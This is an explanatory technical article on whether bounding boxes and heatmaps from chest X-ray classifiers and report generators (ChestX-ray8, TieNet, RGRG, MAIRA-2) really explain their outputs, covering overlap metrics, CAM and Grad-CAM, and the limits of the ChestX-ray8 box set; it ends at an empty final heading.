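# Bounding boxes as explanations for chest X-ray classifiers and generated reports: ChestX-ray8, TieNet, RGRG and grounded reporting

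## What can a box on a chest X-ray explain?

Software that reads chest X-rays produces either a list of diseases with a score for each or a written report. Many systems also mark a region of the image, usually with a bounding box, a rectangle stored as the coordinates of two opposite corners. A doctor who sees "pneumothorax, 87" beside a rectangle over the top of the left lung will probably take the rectangle as the reason for the score. Whether it is the reason depends on how the software produced the rectangle, and there are at least four quite different ways to do so.

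### The image, the classifier and the report

An X-ray machine sends a short burst of radiation through the body onto a detector. Bone absorbs much of the radiation and looks white, soft tissue appears in shades of grey, and air looks black, so healthy lungs are dark. The chest X-ray is the most common diagnostic X-ray examination, according to *Chest X-ray*, a patient guide reviewed by the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology. The frontal view shows both lungs, the heart and large vessels between them, the ribs and collarbones, and any tubes, wires or pacemakers. The pleural space lies between each lung and the chest wall. *Understanding Your Chest X-ray Report* explains that fluid there is a pleural effusion and air there is a pneumothorax.

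A chest X-ray projects everything between the X-ray tube and the detector onto one flat image. Structures overlap, so a box gives a height and a sideways position but no depth. Some disease leaves no visible trace on the image, so there is nothing to put a box around. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, compared a commercial product with CT scans at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They first had to separate the abnormalities that a reader could reasonably see on the X-ray from those that only the CT revealed, such as nodules under 6 mm.

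A finding is something a radiologist would report in an image, such as an effusion or a nodule. A multi-label disease classifier gives an image a separate score for each finding on a fixed list, so an image can have several positives or none. Basar and colleagues tested hChestXR, a commercial product that gives seven yes/no answers per image, each positive at a score of 0.50 or more, and draws one or more boxes for every positive. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes another commercial tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which scores each of ten findings from 0 to 100 and shows location with a heatmap. A heatmap is a coarse grid over the image, with a score at each position for one disease label or one word.

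Radiologists write their reports in prose, under standard sections that include the reason for the examination, the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings section lists what the radiologist saw in each part of the chest, and the impression sums up the main points and recommends any follow-up. In *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, the sample findings for a normal chest include "Lungs are clear. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." Such statements are routine, but they are hard to mark with boxes because an absent pneumothorax has no location. Most of the report generators discussed below try to write the findings section.

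### Why attach a region at all?

The main argument for showing a region is that it lets the reader check the answer. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, points out that a reader given a probability without a location cannot check the model against the image. Tanida, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*, argue that if each sentence of a report is linked to a region, a radiologist can easily verify it and may trust the system more. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, more cautiously present the benefit to verification as a hypothesis.

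Users ask for regions. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, all daily users of chest X-ray software, and 10 AI experts. One radiologist named heatmaps and confidence levels as the most useful information. Another said that if the software flagged something she had missed, she would recheck that spot. An AI professor said, "Heatmap shows what the AI is looking at." A region only has to be in a useful place for a radiologist to recheck it, but its placement is no evidence for the professor's claim about the software's inner workings.

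### Four kinds of region

Some boxes come from a classifier's heatmap. The classifier learns only from image-level labels ("this image shows an effusion"), without disease locations, which is called weak supervision. Software then computes a heatmap for one disease from the network's internal features, keeps the positions above a threshold and draws a rectangle around them, as in *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017). The network's ability to locate a disease is a by-product of learning the labels.

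Some networks assign weights to image positions at each step of writing a report, and the weights for a given word form its attention map. The network in *TieNet* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2018) does this on a 16 by 16 grid and produces a map for every word, including "no" and "of".

RGRG, a system by Tanida and colleagues, takes a third approach. It draws boxes around 29 anatomical regions, such as the left lower lung zone, whether or not anything is wrong there, and writes a sentence for each region it selects. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* has a shorter list of 17 regions, including the lung zones, heart, windpipe and collarbones. The collarbones are included partly because they show whether the patient was rotated, which changes how abnormalities look.

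The fourth kind is a box around the finding itself. Bannur and colleagues define a grounded report as a list of sentences from the findings section, each with at most one observation and zero or more boxes. A box should be as specific as possible while still containing the finding. "No pneumothorax" and "Lungs are clear" need no box, and neither does an abnormality without a specific location, such as "Diffuse opacity". Their model, MAIRA-2, writes the corners of each box as special tokens in the report text.

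In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) object that in systems of this type, the text-writing part of the network has to learn the link between a sentence and a place, and the model's structure does not guarantee it. Their system, CheXTR, first predicts each finding's name, attributes and location together, choosing the location from 187 anatomical regions. A template or a small language model then writes sentences from these predictions. CheXTR falls between the third and fourth kinds because its training locations are mostly the regions named in the original reports.

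### Three claims that a reader may take from a region

A region-level explanation is a box or map that a system shows to a user as the reason for a prediction or a sentence. The user can take it to support any of these claims:

1. The finding is here.
2. The sentence refers to this place.
3. The model's output depended on this place.

Testing the first claim means comparing the region with a radiologist's mark or a CT scan, while testing the second means comparing it with the meaning of the sentence. The second claim fails if "small left effusion" is paired with a box on the right lung. It can hold even when there is no disease, as when "The left lung is clear" is paired with a box around the left lung.

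The third claim is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the model's output depended on. Testing it requires changing the image and observing the output, not just looking at the region. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) describes one such test, which covers each of the image's 256 patches in turn and records how the answer changes. A heatmap passes only if the patches it highlights matter to the output and it overlaps the finding better than shifted or randomly placed control boxes.

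An invented case shows how the first claim can hold while the third fails. A patient has a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and a chest tube, a drain that lets the air out, entering low on the side of the chest. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) note in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* that such tubes are a common treatment for pneumothorax, so a model trained on hospital images can pick up the tube as a sign of the disease. Suppose one part of the model gives the score, and a separate part, trained on radiologists' boxes, gives the corners of the box. The score is 0.93, and the box is almost exactly the one a radiologist would draw around the pocket of air.

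An engineer now paints out the tube and leaves the air, and the score drops to 0.08. When she restores the tube and paints out the air, the score stays at 0.91. The box marks the finding correctly, but the score came from the tube, which is outside the box. The tube is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the disease itself.

This patient comes to no harm, since the answer is right and treatment has begun. But a patient with an untreated pneumothorax and no tube may get a low score, and one who still has a tube after the lung has re-expanded may get a false alarm. The ChestX-ray8 paper reprints a report of a tube without a pneumothorax, which reads "chest tube remains in place, tip in the left apex. no pneumothorax."

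The same report illustrates a complication. The air in the invented case is at the apex, the top of the lung, so the box can also contain the tip of a tube. If the model relied on the tip, covering the box would lower the score and the third claim would pass, even though the score did not depend on the air. Covering the box tests whether the score depends on that region, which is weaker evidence than showing that it depends on the finding there.

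A model can also depend on exactly the area it highlights and still be wrong about the disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports on two network architectures at three sites in two countries. Heatmaps for false alarms were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct alarms, and the heatmaps gave clear information about errors for only one combination of network and site. The paper's proposed explanation is that a confident false alarm arises from strong apparent evidence in the chest, which is also where the evidence for a true alarm lies.

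Better localization need not make an explanation more faithful to the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier with and without an extra objective that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the objective, the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Of three tests that remove or restore parts of the image, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study used one network and one random seed on MRI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chest X-rays, but the distinction between localization and faithfulness does.

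### Measuring overlap: IoU and IoBB

Researchers score the first claim by the overlap between a predicted box and a true one, usually a box that a radiologist drew. There are two common measures:

- IoU (intersection over union) is the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two boxes cover together.
- IoBB is the area of overlap divided by the area of the predicted box alone.

Both run from 0 to 1. Take a true box of 200 by 200 pixels, an area of 40,000, and three predictions:

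| Predicted box | Overlap | Area covered together | IoU | IoBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 by 400, containing the true box | 40,000 | 160,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 by 100, inside the true box | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 200 by 200, shifted sideways by 100 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first row is the ChestX-ray8 paper's example of an IoBB of 0.25, a predicted box twice as wide and twice as high as the true one. The second row shows IoBB's bias toward small boxes. The small box misses three quarters of the finding but still gets a perfect IoBB, because IoBB measures only how much of the predicted box lies inside the true one. IoBB can never be lower than IoU, since the predicted box is never larger than the union of the two boxes. Papers usually count a box as correct if its score clears a threshold, and at a threshold of 0.5 the small box passes on IoBB and fails on IoU.

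Box size also limits IoU. Qiu notes that a box with ρ times the area of the true one cannot score above 1/ρ, however well centred it is. In Qiu's tests, the typical box from class activation mapping, a standard way to get a heatmap from a classifier, had 5.92 times the area of the true box, which caps its IoU at 0.17. A box that is too small by the same factor has the same cap, so IoU does not reward shrinking the way IoBB does. Qiu requires every claim to hold under IoU.

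Small findings are another problem, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists for IoU. Shifting a 400 by 400 pixel box around a heart 16 pixels sideways still gives an IoU of 0.92, but the same shift of a 32 by 32 pixel box around a nodule reduces the IoU to 0.33.

### AUC, precision and recall

AUC, precision and recall measure whether the label or sentence is right, and they don't depend on the box unless location is built into them. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking, and it doesn't require a threshold. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system finds. For report generators, the unit can be a sentence instead of an image.

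AUC can look good when a finding is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains that a large number of true negatives makes AUC insensitive to small changes in performance on the rare positives, which precision and recall do pick up. In the study by Basar and colleagues, only 21 of 940 patients had a visible pneumothorax. The software found 19 of them (90%) and correctly cleared 98% of the other 919. The remaining 2% is about 18 false alarms, so only about half of its pneumothorax alarms were right. Basar and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if a box for the same finding was in the right place, but they did not measure IoU.

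## How does a classifier trained only on disease labels produce a box?

In 2017 Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays with eight disease labels, which software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. A radiologist had drawn boxes on fewer than 1,000 of the images, and the team used those boxes only for testing. The classifier could still produce its own boxes because it was a convolutional network, which computes features at each position in the image and discards the positions only near the end.

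### From the image to a score

They started from four networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The best of the four was ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. They removed the last layers of each network, which turn the features into a decision about photographs, and added four new ones:

1. The transition layer converts the features to a standard size, a square grid of 8, 16 or 32 positions a side with D numbers at each position. D is 2,048 for ResNet-50. The grid of values for any one of the D numbers is a feature map.
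2. The pooling layer reduces each feature map to a single number, which discards the positions.
3. The prediction layer has one list of D weights for each disease. It multiplies the pooled numbers by the weights and adds them up to give that disease's score.
4. The loss layer compares the scores with the labels during training.

Most labels are negative, since 84,312 of the 108,948 images had no disease. A network can do well on such data by giving every disease a low score. Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to errors on positive labels. In a batch with 640 labels, 20 of them positive, an error on a positive label has a weight of 32 (640/20) and an error on a negative one has a weight of 1.03 (640/620). This raised the AUC for pneumonia, a rare label, from 0.52 to 0.63.

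### From the score to a heatmap

Take one disease. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), wₖ the weight of that feature map for the disease, and N the number of positions. Average pooling takes the plain mean of each feature map:

pₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The score z is the weighted sum of the pooled values plus a constant b, the bias:

z = Σₖ wₖ pₖ + b

The heatmap M uses the same weights without the pooling, so every position gets its own value:

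M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

This is the class activation map, or CAM. The network needs no further training to produce it. Averaging M over all positions gives

mean of M = Σₖ wₖ · (mean of Aₖ) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ = z − b

With average pooling, the heatmap's mean is the disease score minus the bias, so the heatmap divides that amount exactly among the positions. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* concludes that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score, so it can't independently confirm the score.

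This gives only limited support to the third claim, that the output depended on the marked place. The division is exact on the feature grid, but the features at each position draw on a much wider area of the image than the small square beneath it. A high value at one position therefore doesn't prove that the evidence lay in that square.

The exact division also depends on average pooling, and Wang and colleagues got their best classification with a different kind. Log-sum-exp pooling replaces the mean with

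pₖ = (1/r) · log[ (1/N) · Σᵢⱼ exp(r · Aₖ(i, j)) ]

The result is close to the mean when r is near 0 and close to the maximum when r is very large. ChestX-ray8 tested seven values of r from 0.1 to 12, and 10 worked best. A high r makes sense for disease because a small bright spot barely changes the mean of a feature map but can set its maximum.

The score now contains something that the heatmap leaves out:

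z − b = mean of M + Σₖ wₖ · (pₖ − mean of Aₖ)

The difference between pₖ and the mean is zero for a flat feature map and large for one with a sharp peak. In a small invented example, two feature maps have four positions each, the weights are +1 and −1, and the bias is 0.

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Heatmap | Score, average pooling | Score, log-sum-exp, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.86 |
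| Image B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

The two heatmaps are identical, so average pooling must give the images the same score. Log-sum-exp pooling gives them scores equivalent to probabilities of 98% and 51%. A reader who saw only the heatmaps could not tell which image had the confident prediction.

Grad-CAM is a more general way to get a heatmap, and most of the comparisons below use it. It computes the gradient of the disease score with respect to each value in the feature maps, which measures how much the score would change if that value changed slightly. It averages these gradients over the positions in each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Since it needs only gradients, it also works on networks without a pooling layer.

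With average pooling, the gradient is wₖ/N at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the class activation map divided by N. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* confirmed this on eight X-rays. After rescaling, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25. With log-sum-exp pooling, the gradient is larger at the peaks, but its average over the positions is still wₖ/N. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map, even though that map no longer adds up to the score.

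### From the heatmap to a box

The last step turns each heatmap into boxes without using the network. Wang and colleagues rescaled the heatmap to run from 0 to 255, kept the positions above 60, and drew a box around each connected area that remained. They then repeated this with a threshold of 180. The two thresholds, which they described as ad hoc, together gave about one to three boxes per heatmap.

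Suppose a heatmap runs from −1 to 3 before rescaling. The threshold of 60 falls at −0.06 and the threshold of 180 at 1.82, so the lower threshold gives a large box and the higher one gives one or more smaller boxes inside it. If a second heatmap runs from −1 to 0.2, the same thresholds fall at −0.72 and −0.15. Rescaling stretches both maps to the same range, and the hottest position always ends up at 255. The software can therefore draw a box for a disease with a very low score, and a viewer needs the score to tell that box from one for a confident prediction.

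The grid also limits how precise a box can be. With 32 positions a side on an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. A nodule 50 pixels across spans two or three positions, and the hot area tends to spread further because each position's features draw on a wide area of the image. Wang and colleagues noted that the boxes often came out larger than the radiologist's, so they scored them mainly by IoBB and put the IoU results in the supplement.

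### What the 2017 boxes achieved

The table gives the ResNet-50 results, including how well the network classified each disease. Atelectasis is collapsed lung tissue, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and infiltration is a loose term for hazy patches in the lung. "Located" is the share of the radiologist's boxes that a predicted box matched.

| Disease | AUC | Located, IoBB above 0.1 | False positives per image | Located, IoU above 0.5 | False positives per image |
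|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Infiltration | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Pneumonia | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| Atelectasis | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| Effusion | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Mass | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Nodule | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

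An IoBB above 0.1 is a loose test, because a box with nine times the area of the finding passes if it contains the whole finding. When the test changes to an IoU above 0.5, the score for cardiomegaly falls from 0.99 to 0.18, and the scores for all other diseases fall to 0.11 or less. False positives rise because each box that fails the stricter test counts as one.

The AUC column shows that the network could classify a disease well and still locate it poorly. Pneumothorax had the second-best AUC but the third-worst localisation on the loose test. The AUC was much higher for nodules than for masses, but the network located nodules less than half as often.

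Wang and colleagues intended the boxes to give "some instructive location information" for later uses such as writing reports automatically. They did not present the boxes as precise, and they expected a better box-drawing method to improve the results. In one of their examples, the heatmap peaks over the lower left lung, and the radiologist's report mentions "left basilar" atelectasis. A rough location like this is enough to help choose a word for a report.

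They later repeated the experiment on ChestX-ray14, an extension of the dataset to 112,120 images and 14 labels, and kept each patient's images in the same subset. Localisation accuracy on the loose test rose from 0.44 to 0.59 for masses, fell from 0.73 to 0.62 for atelectasis, and barely changed for nodules, from 0.16 to 0.15. At an IoBB above 0.5, the network located no nodules.

### Adding a few boxes to the training

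The obvious remedy is to show the network some disease locations during training. *Thoracic Disease Identification and Localization with Limited Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) divides each image into a grid with 12, 16 or 20 patches on each side, and its network predicts a probability pⱼ of each disease in each patch. The network trains on two kinds of image, with a different formula for each.

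For an image with a radiologist's box, every patch that touches the box should be positive and every other patch negative:

P = (product of pⱼ over patches in the box) × (product of 1 − pⱼ over patches outside it)

For an image with only a label, at least one patch somewhere should be positive:

P = 1 − (product of 1 − pⱼ over all patches)

The second formula also gives the disease score for a new image. The region shown to the user is the set of patches with a probability above 0.5, which need not form a rectangle. The score and the region come from the same patch probabilities, so they are more closely linked than in most later systems.

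Multiplying hundreds of numbers below 1 can produce a result so small that the computer rounds it to 0. To avoid this, Li and colleagues rescaled every factor to between 0.98 and 1. As a result, one patch with a probability of 1 gives the image a score of only 0.02, and it takes 35 such patches, or 14% of a 16 by 16 grid, to pass 0.5. Training on images that have only a label therefore favors marking a wide area, which may be one reason why the network located disease so poorly here when trained on labels alone.

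Without any boxes in training, the network failed to locate most diseases. Localisation accuracy rose as the number of images with boxes went from 0 to 704, with the number of images without boxes fixed at 111,240. Adding label-only images to a fixed 704 images with boxes improved localisation at first and then worsened it for all eight diseases. The network located pneumonia and cardiomegaly very well with no label-only images.

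Training with boxes also improved classification, even for diseases that no box marked. For edema, one such disease, a model trained on 704 images with boxes and 44,496 without had a higher AUC than one trained on 88,892 images without boxes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the features that all the diseases share.

### Choosing among candidate regions

*Region Proposals for Saliency Map Refinement for Weakly-supervised Disease Localisation and Classification* (Hermoza, Maicas and colleagues, 2020) tries to improve the boxes without training on any. It argues that nothing penalises an ordinary heatmap for highlighting areas unrelated to the disease, so it adds a second module that starts from 395 candidate regions of three sizes. During training, the module picks one region per disease and crops the image to it, and another network classifies the crop. If the crop doesn't contain the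 evidence, the classification gets worse, and the error pushes the module toward a better region.

To make the final box, the method multiplies the heatmap by a map of the favoured regions, applies a threshold, and draws the smallest rectangle around the largest remaining area. Combining the two maps raised the average IoU to 0.285, from 0.257 with the heatmap alone. In principle, the finer heatmap, with 128 positions a side, also helps with small findings.

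These boxes explain the disease score less well than a plain heatmap does. The model calculates the score by pooling the heatmap, but the boxes also depend on a region module that isn't used in that calculation.

The share of radiologists' boxes located at an IoU above 0.5 compares as follows:

| Disease | Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Li and colleagues, 2017 | Hermoza and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
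| Cardiomegaly | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Infiltration | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pneumonia | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Atelectasis | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Effusion | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Mass | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Nodule | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The big gain was in cardiomegaly, the easiest case because the heart is large and always in about the same place. A network can learn a good box without relying much on the particular image. For nodules and pneumothorax, the region proposals did little or nothing at this threshold, and the box-trained network did only somewhat better.

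The methods in the three columns also had different amounts of help from the radiologists' boxes. Li and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, each time training on 80% of the images with boxes and testing on the other 20%. Hermoza and colleagues did not train on boxes but used them to choose the threshold for each disease, which they say other methods in the field also do. Some of the measured accuracy therefore comes from the boxes, even in a method classed as weakly supervised.

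Comparisons of the classification scores have a similar problem. Hermoza and colleagues warn that many papers split the images at random, which can put one patient's X-rays in both the training and the test set. Li and colleagues report AUCs averaging 0.81 for their method, but Hermoza and colleagues list its average as 0.74 in a comparison restricted to the published split.

### Using radiologists' eye movements

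Boxes are expensive because an expert has to draw them. Radiologists already look at the relevant places when they dictate a report, and an eye tracker can record where they look. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2023) uses such recordings from five radiologists in place of boxes.

Radiologists first scan the whole image in silence, so a map of their gaze over the full session would highlight many healthy areas. While dictating, though, they usually look at the region that the current or next sentence describes. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore searched the dictation for disease words and kept only the eye fixations in a time window around each mention. The window opens 1.5 seconds before the sentence starts, or at the start of the previous sentence if that is later, and closes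 at the last mention of the disease. They chose it by comparing many possible windows with ellipses that the radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities.

Each fixation becomes a blurred spot, brighter the longer it lasted, and the spots form a heatmap for the disease. If a radiologist mentions two abnormalities in one sentence, such as a left effusion and a right nodule, both get the same heatmap. In these cases, the gaze data is weaker evidence for the second claim, that the marked place is the one the words refer to.

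A network trained with the loss of Li and colleagues on 1,724 images with gaze data and 187,519 with labels only produced heatmaps that overlapped the drawn ellipses more than those of a network trained on labels alone. Classification barely changed. For pleural abnormalities, the AUC was 0.868 with labels only, 0.868 with gaze and 0.869 for a third network trained with the ellipses. Some diseases had very few training images to learn a location from, such as pneumothorax with 48 and fracture with 34.

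One of the tested heatmaps comes from a separate part of the network, added to predict the gaze map in high resolution. The network does not use this part to compute the disease score. The heatmap may locate the abnormality accurately and still be a separate prediction from the score, like the separately trained box in the invented pneumothorax case.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods (2021)* used gaze to evaluate heatmaps instead of to train a model. Gaze and heatmaps both tend to concentrate at the centre of an image, so they can agree for reasons unrelated to disease. After correcting for this, the study found that heatmaps could resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze did. Since radiologists scan nearly the whole image, matching their gaze is an easier test than locating a particular finding.

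### How heatmaps compare with radiologists

CheXlocalize is a benchmark for that harder test. It contains chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with outlines of ten findings, one of which is support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), two board-certified radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images to measure how well a person does at the task. The human comparison matters because radiologists disagree about where a hazy finding ends, so even an expert won't get a perfect score.

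The benchmark uses two measures, average IoU between the outlines and hit rate. Hit rate is based on a single point, which is the radiologist's choice of the point that best represents the finding or the heatmap's hottest pixel. The point counts as a hit if it falls inside the reference outline, so hit rate doesn't penalize a heatmap for being too large.

The benchmark compared seven heatmap methods and three network architectures. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, generally performed best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The comparison included only images where the finding was present and the network had detected it, so these location errors are in addition to any diagnostic errors.

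Results varied widely by finding. For lung lesions, which are mostly small, the heatmaps' IoU was 76% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis, the heatmaps had a higher IoU than the radiologists but not a higher hit rate. The network recognised support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest pixel lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Heatmaps did worse on small, long or irregular findings, since a coarse grid spreads a thin tube over a broad area.

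A box can miss because the network used evidence from the wrong place, or because it used the right evidence and the heatmap method displayed it badly. The benchmark measures the network and the heatmap method together, so a low score doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* repeated the comparison in 2026 with networks trained on the ChestX-ray14 labels. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's hottest point for DenseNet-121 was inside the outline in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' point. The rate for a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches, was 38.1%. Grad-CAM seems poorly suited to that architecture, since its maps didn't agree well with those of two other explanation methods.

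The hottest point of DenseNet-121's heatmap fell inside 48.7% of the boxes at its own training hospital and 32.7% at two hospitals in Hanoi. The rate was 96% for cardiomegaly at the training hospital and 5% in Hanoi for pleural thickening, which appears as a thin line along the edge of the lung. On CheXlocalize, DenseNet-121's hottest point was right for 54% of all findings and 69% of those the model classified as positive. For the transformer, the figures were 37% and 15%.

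CheXlocalize is still used for newer kinds of model. *Beyond Diagnosis* applies it to multimodal language models, which answer questions about an image in text, and *MedicalPatchNet* uses it to compare Grad-CAM with a classifier that scores patches of the image separately.

Nodule localisation on the ChestX-ray8 boxes has improved a great deal, but most nodules are still missed. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a vision transformer that is trained on labels and localises disease without relying on gradients. At an IoU above 0.5, it located 15% of nodules with images 224 pixels wide and 23% with images 512 pixels wide. The published methods it was compared with reached at most 1.3%, about the same as in 2017.

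Part of the progress came from the step that turns a map into a box, which Wang and colleagues had done with two fixed thresholds. *CLARiTy* uses adjustable settings for this step, fitted on validation images and frozen before the test. Refitting only these settings for images from other sources improved the boxes at the strictest evaluation threshold on both datasets tested. The same classifier can therefore produce better or worse boxes depending on these settings.

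Readers therefore need to know which boxes the developers used for fitting and which for testing. *Anatomy-Structured Hierarchical MIL for Weakly-Supervised Thoracic Disease Detection in Chest X-rays* (2026) divides the 880 images with boxes into 432 for validation and 448 for testing. It also trains an ordinary object detector on the 432 to compare with the label-only methods. If a few hundred boxes are available to tune a label-only method, they could instead train a detector directly, so the label-only method needs some advantage over that detector.

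## What can the ChestX-ray8 boxes validate, and what can they not?

Most of the localisation scores above come from one small set of boxes. Wang and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center released it with ChestX-ray8 in 2017, and researchers still test new methods on it. How much a good score means depends on how the radiologist drew the boxes and what they left unmarked.

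### How the radiologist drew the boxes

Wang and colleagues selected 200 cases of each of the eight diseases. For each case, a board-certified radiologist received the image and one disease keyword, and boxed only that disease. The released file has a row for each box, with the image name, disease, position of the top left corner, width and height.

Software had taken the keyword from the original report, so the radiologist knew what to look for and only had to find it. That is easier than reading the X-ray from scratch, and the boxes are weak evidence of how often a radiologist would have noticed the disease unprompted.

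Wang and colleagues left the boxes unchanged when they expanded the dataset into ChestX-ray14, so the six new labels (consolidation, edema, emphysema, fibrosis, pleural thickening and hernia) have no boxes.

### How many boxes are there?

Published counts of the ChestX-ray8 boxes differ. Wang and colleagues report 1,600 boxes on 983 images. The NIH Clinical Center's release notes, *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*, mention boxes for about 1,000 images. Li and colleagues give 984 boxes on 880 images, while *CXray-EffDet*, a paper on a detector trained with the boxes, gives 984 as the number of images. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review by Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), omits the boxes and lists ChestX-ray14 as having only image-level labels.

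The 2017 results show that there are 984 boxes. Each accuracy is the number of located boxes divided by the total for that disease, so a reader can work back to the total. For pneumothorax, the accuracies at the five IoBB thresholds are 0.4591, 0.3469, 0.1836, 0.1020 and 0.0816, which are 45, 34, 18, 10 and 8 out of 98. The totals for the eight diseases add up to 984. The false-positive averages also fit this total. For example, the average for cardiomegaly is 0.3506, which equals 345/984, whereas 345/983 would be 0.3510.

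ChestX-ray8 has 984 boxes, as Li and colleagues counted. If they are also right that the boxes are spread over 880 images, at most 104 images have more than one box.

The figure of 1,600 is probably the number of cases the team selected, 200 for each of eight diseases. Wang and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 616. The radiologist may have drawn no box where the disease was not visible. If so, the boxed images are the clearer examples, and scores on them are somewhat inflated.

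### How precise are the scores?

The network located 45 of the 98 pneumothoraces at an IoBB above 0.1, a proportion p of 0.459. The standard error of a proportion is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.459 × 0.541 / 98) = 0.050

and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% margin of 0.099. The network's true rate on similar images could be anywhere from about 36% to 56%, or 10 points either way.

The table gives the same kind of range for all eight diseases, calculated with Wilson's formula, which also works near 0% and 100%. The last column gives the average box area, which *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) measured for 204 of the boxes.

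| Disease | Boxes | Located in 2017, IoBB above 0.1 | 95% range | Average box as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 79 | 13 | 10–26% | 0.5% |
| Atelectasis | 180 | 131 | 66–79% | 3.2% |
| Mass | 85 | 37 | 33–54% | 4.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 98 | 45 | 36–56% | 5.3% |
| Effusion | 153 | 109 | 64–78% | 5.9% |
| Infiltration | 123 | 97 | 71–85% | 11.4% |
| Pneumonia | 120 | 90 | 67–82% | 15.2% |
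| Cardiomegaly | 146 | 145 | 96–100% | 17.6% |

Wang and colleagues thought the boxes might be enough for "a reasonable estimate" of localisation. There are enough boxes to show that the network located enlarged hearts far more often than nodules, but too few to rank methods that differ by a few points. The small drop in the nodule score when the team retrained on ChestX-ray14 came from a single box. On the strict test, an IoU above 0.5, the network located one of the 79 nodules, though its true rate could be as high as 7%.

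Two methods tested on the same boxes can be compared more precisely than these ranges suggest, but only if we know which boxes each method located. Suppose one method locates six more pneumothoraces than another. The difference is probably real if it located all the ones the other did plus six more, but it could easily be chance if it located 16 that the other missed and missed 10 that the other located.

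The ranges also assume that the boxes are independent. The radiologist Oakden Rayner (2022) found that 84% of the images in ChestX-ray14 belong to patients with more than one image, many of them probably intensive-care patients whose daily X-rays barely change. If the boxed images include such repeats, the real uncertainty is larger.

Keeping the test images out of training leaves even fewer boxes for validation. In the split that Wollek and colleagues used, 204 of the boxes were on test images, including 18 around nodules. Their best network located 11 of the 18 nodules at an IoU of at least 0.1, which is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 80%.

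### What a match shows

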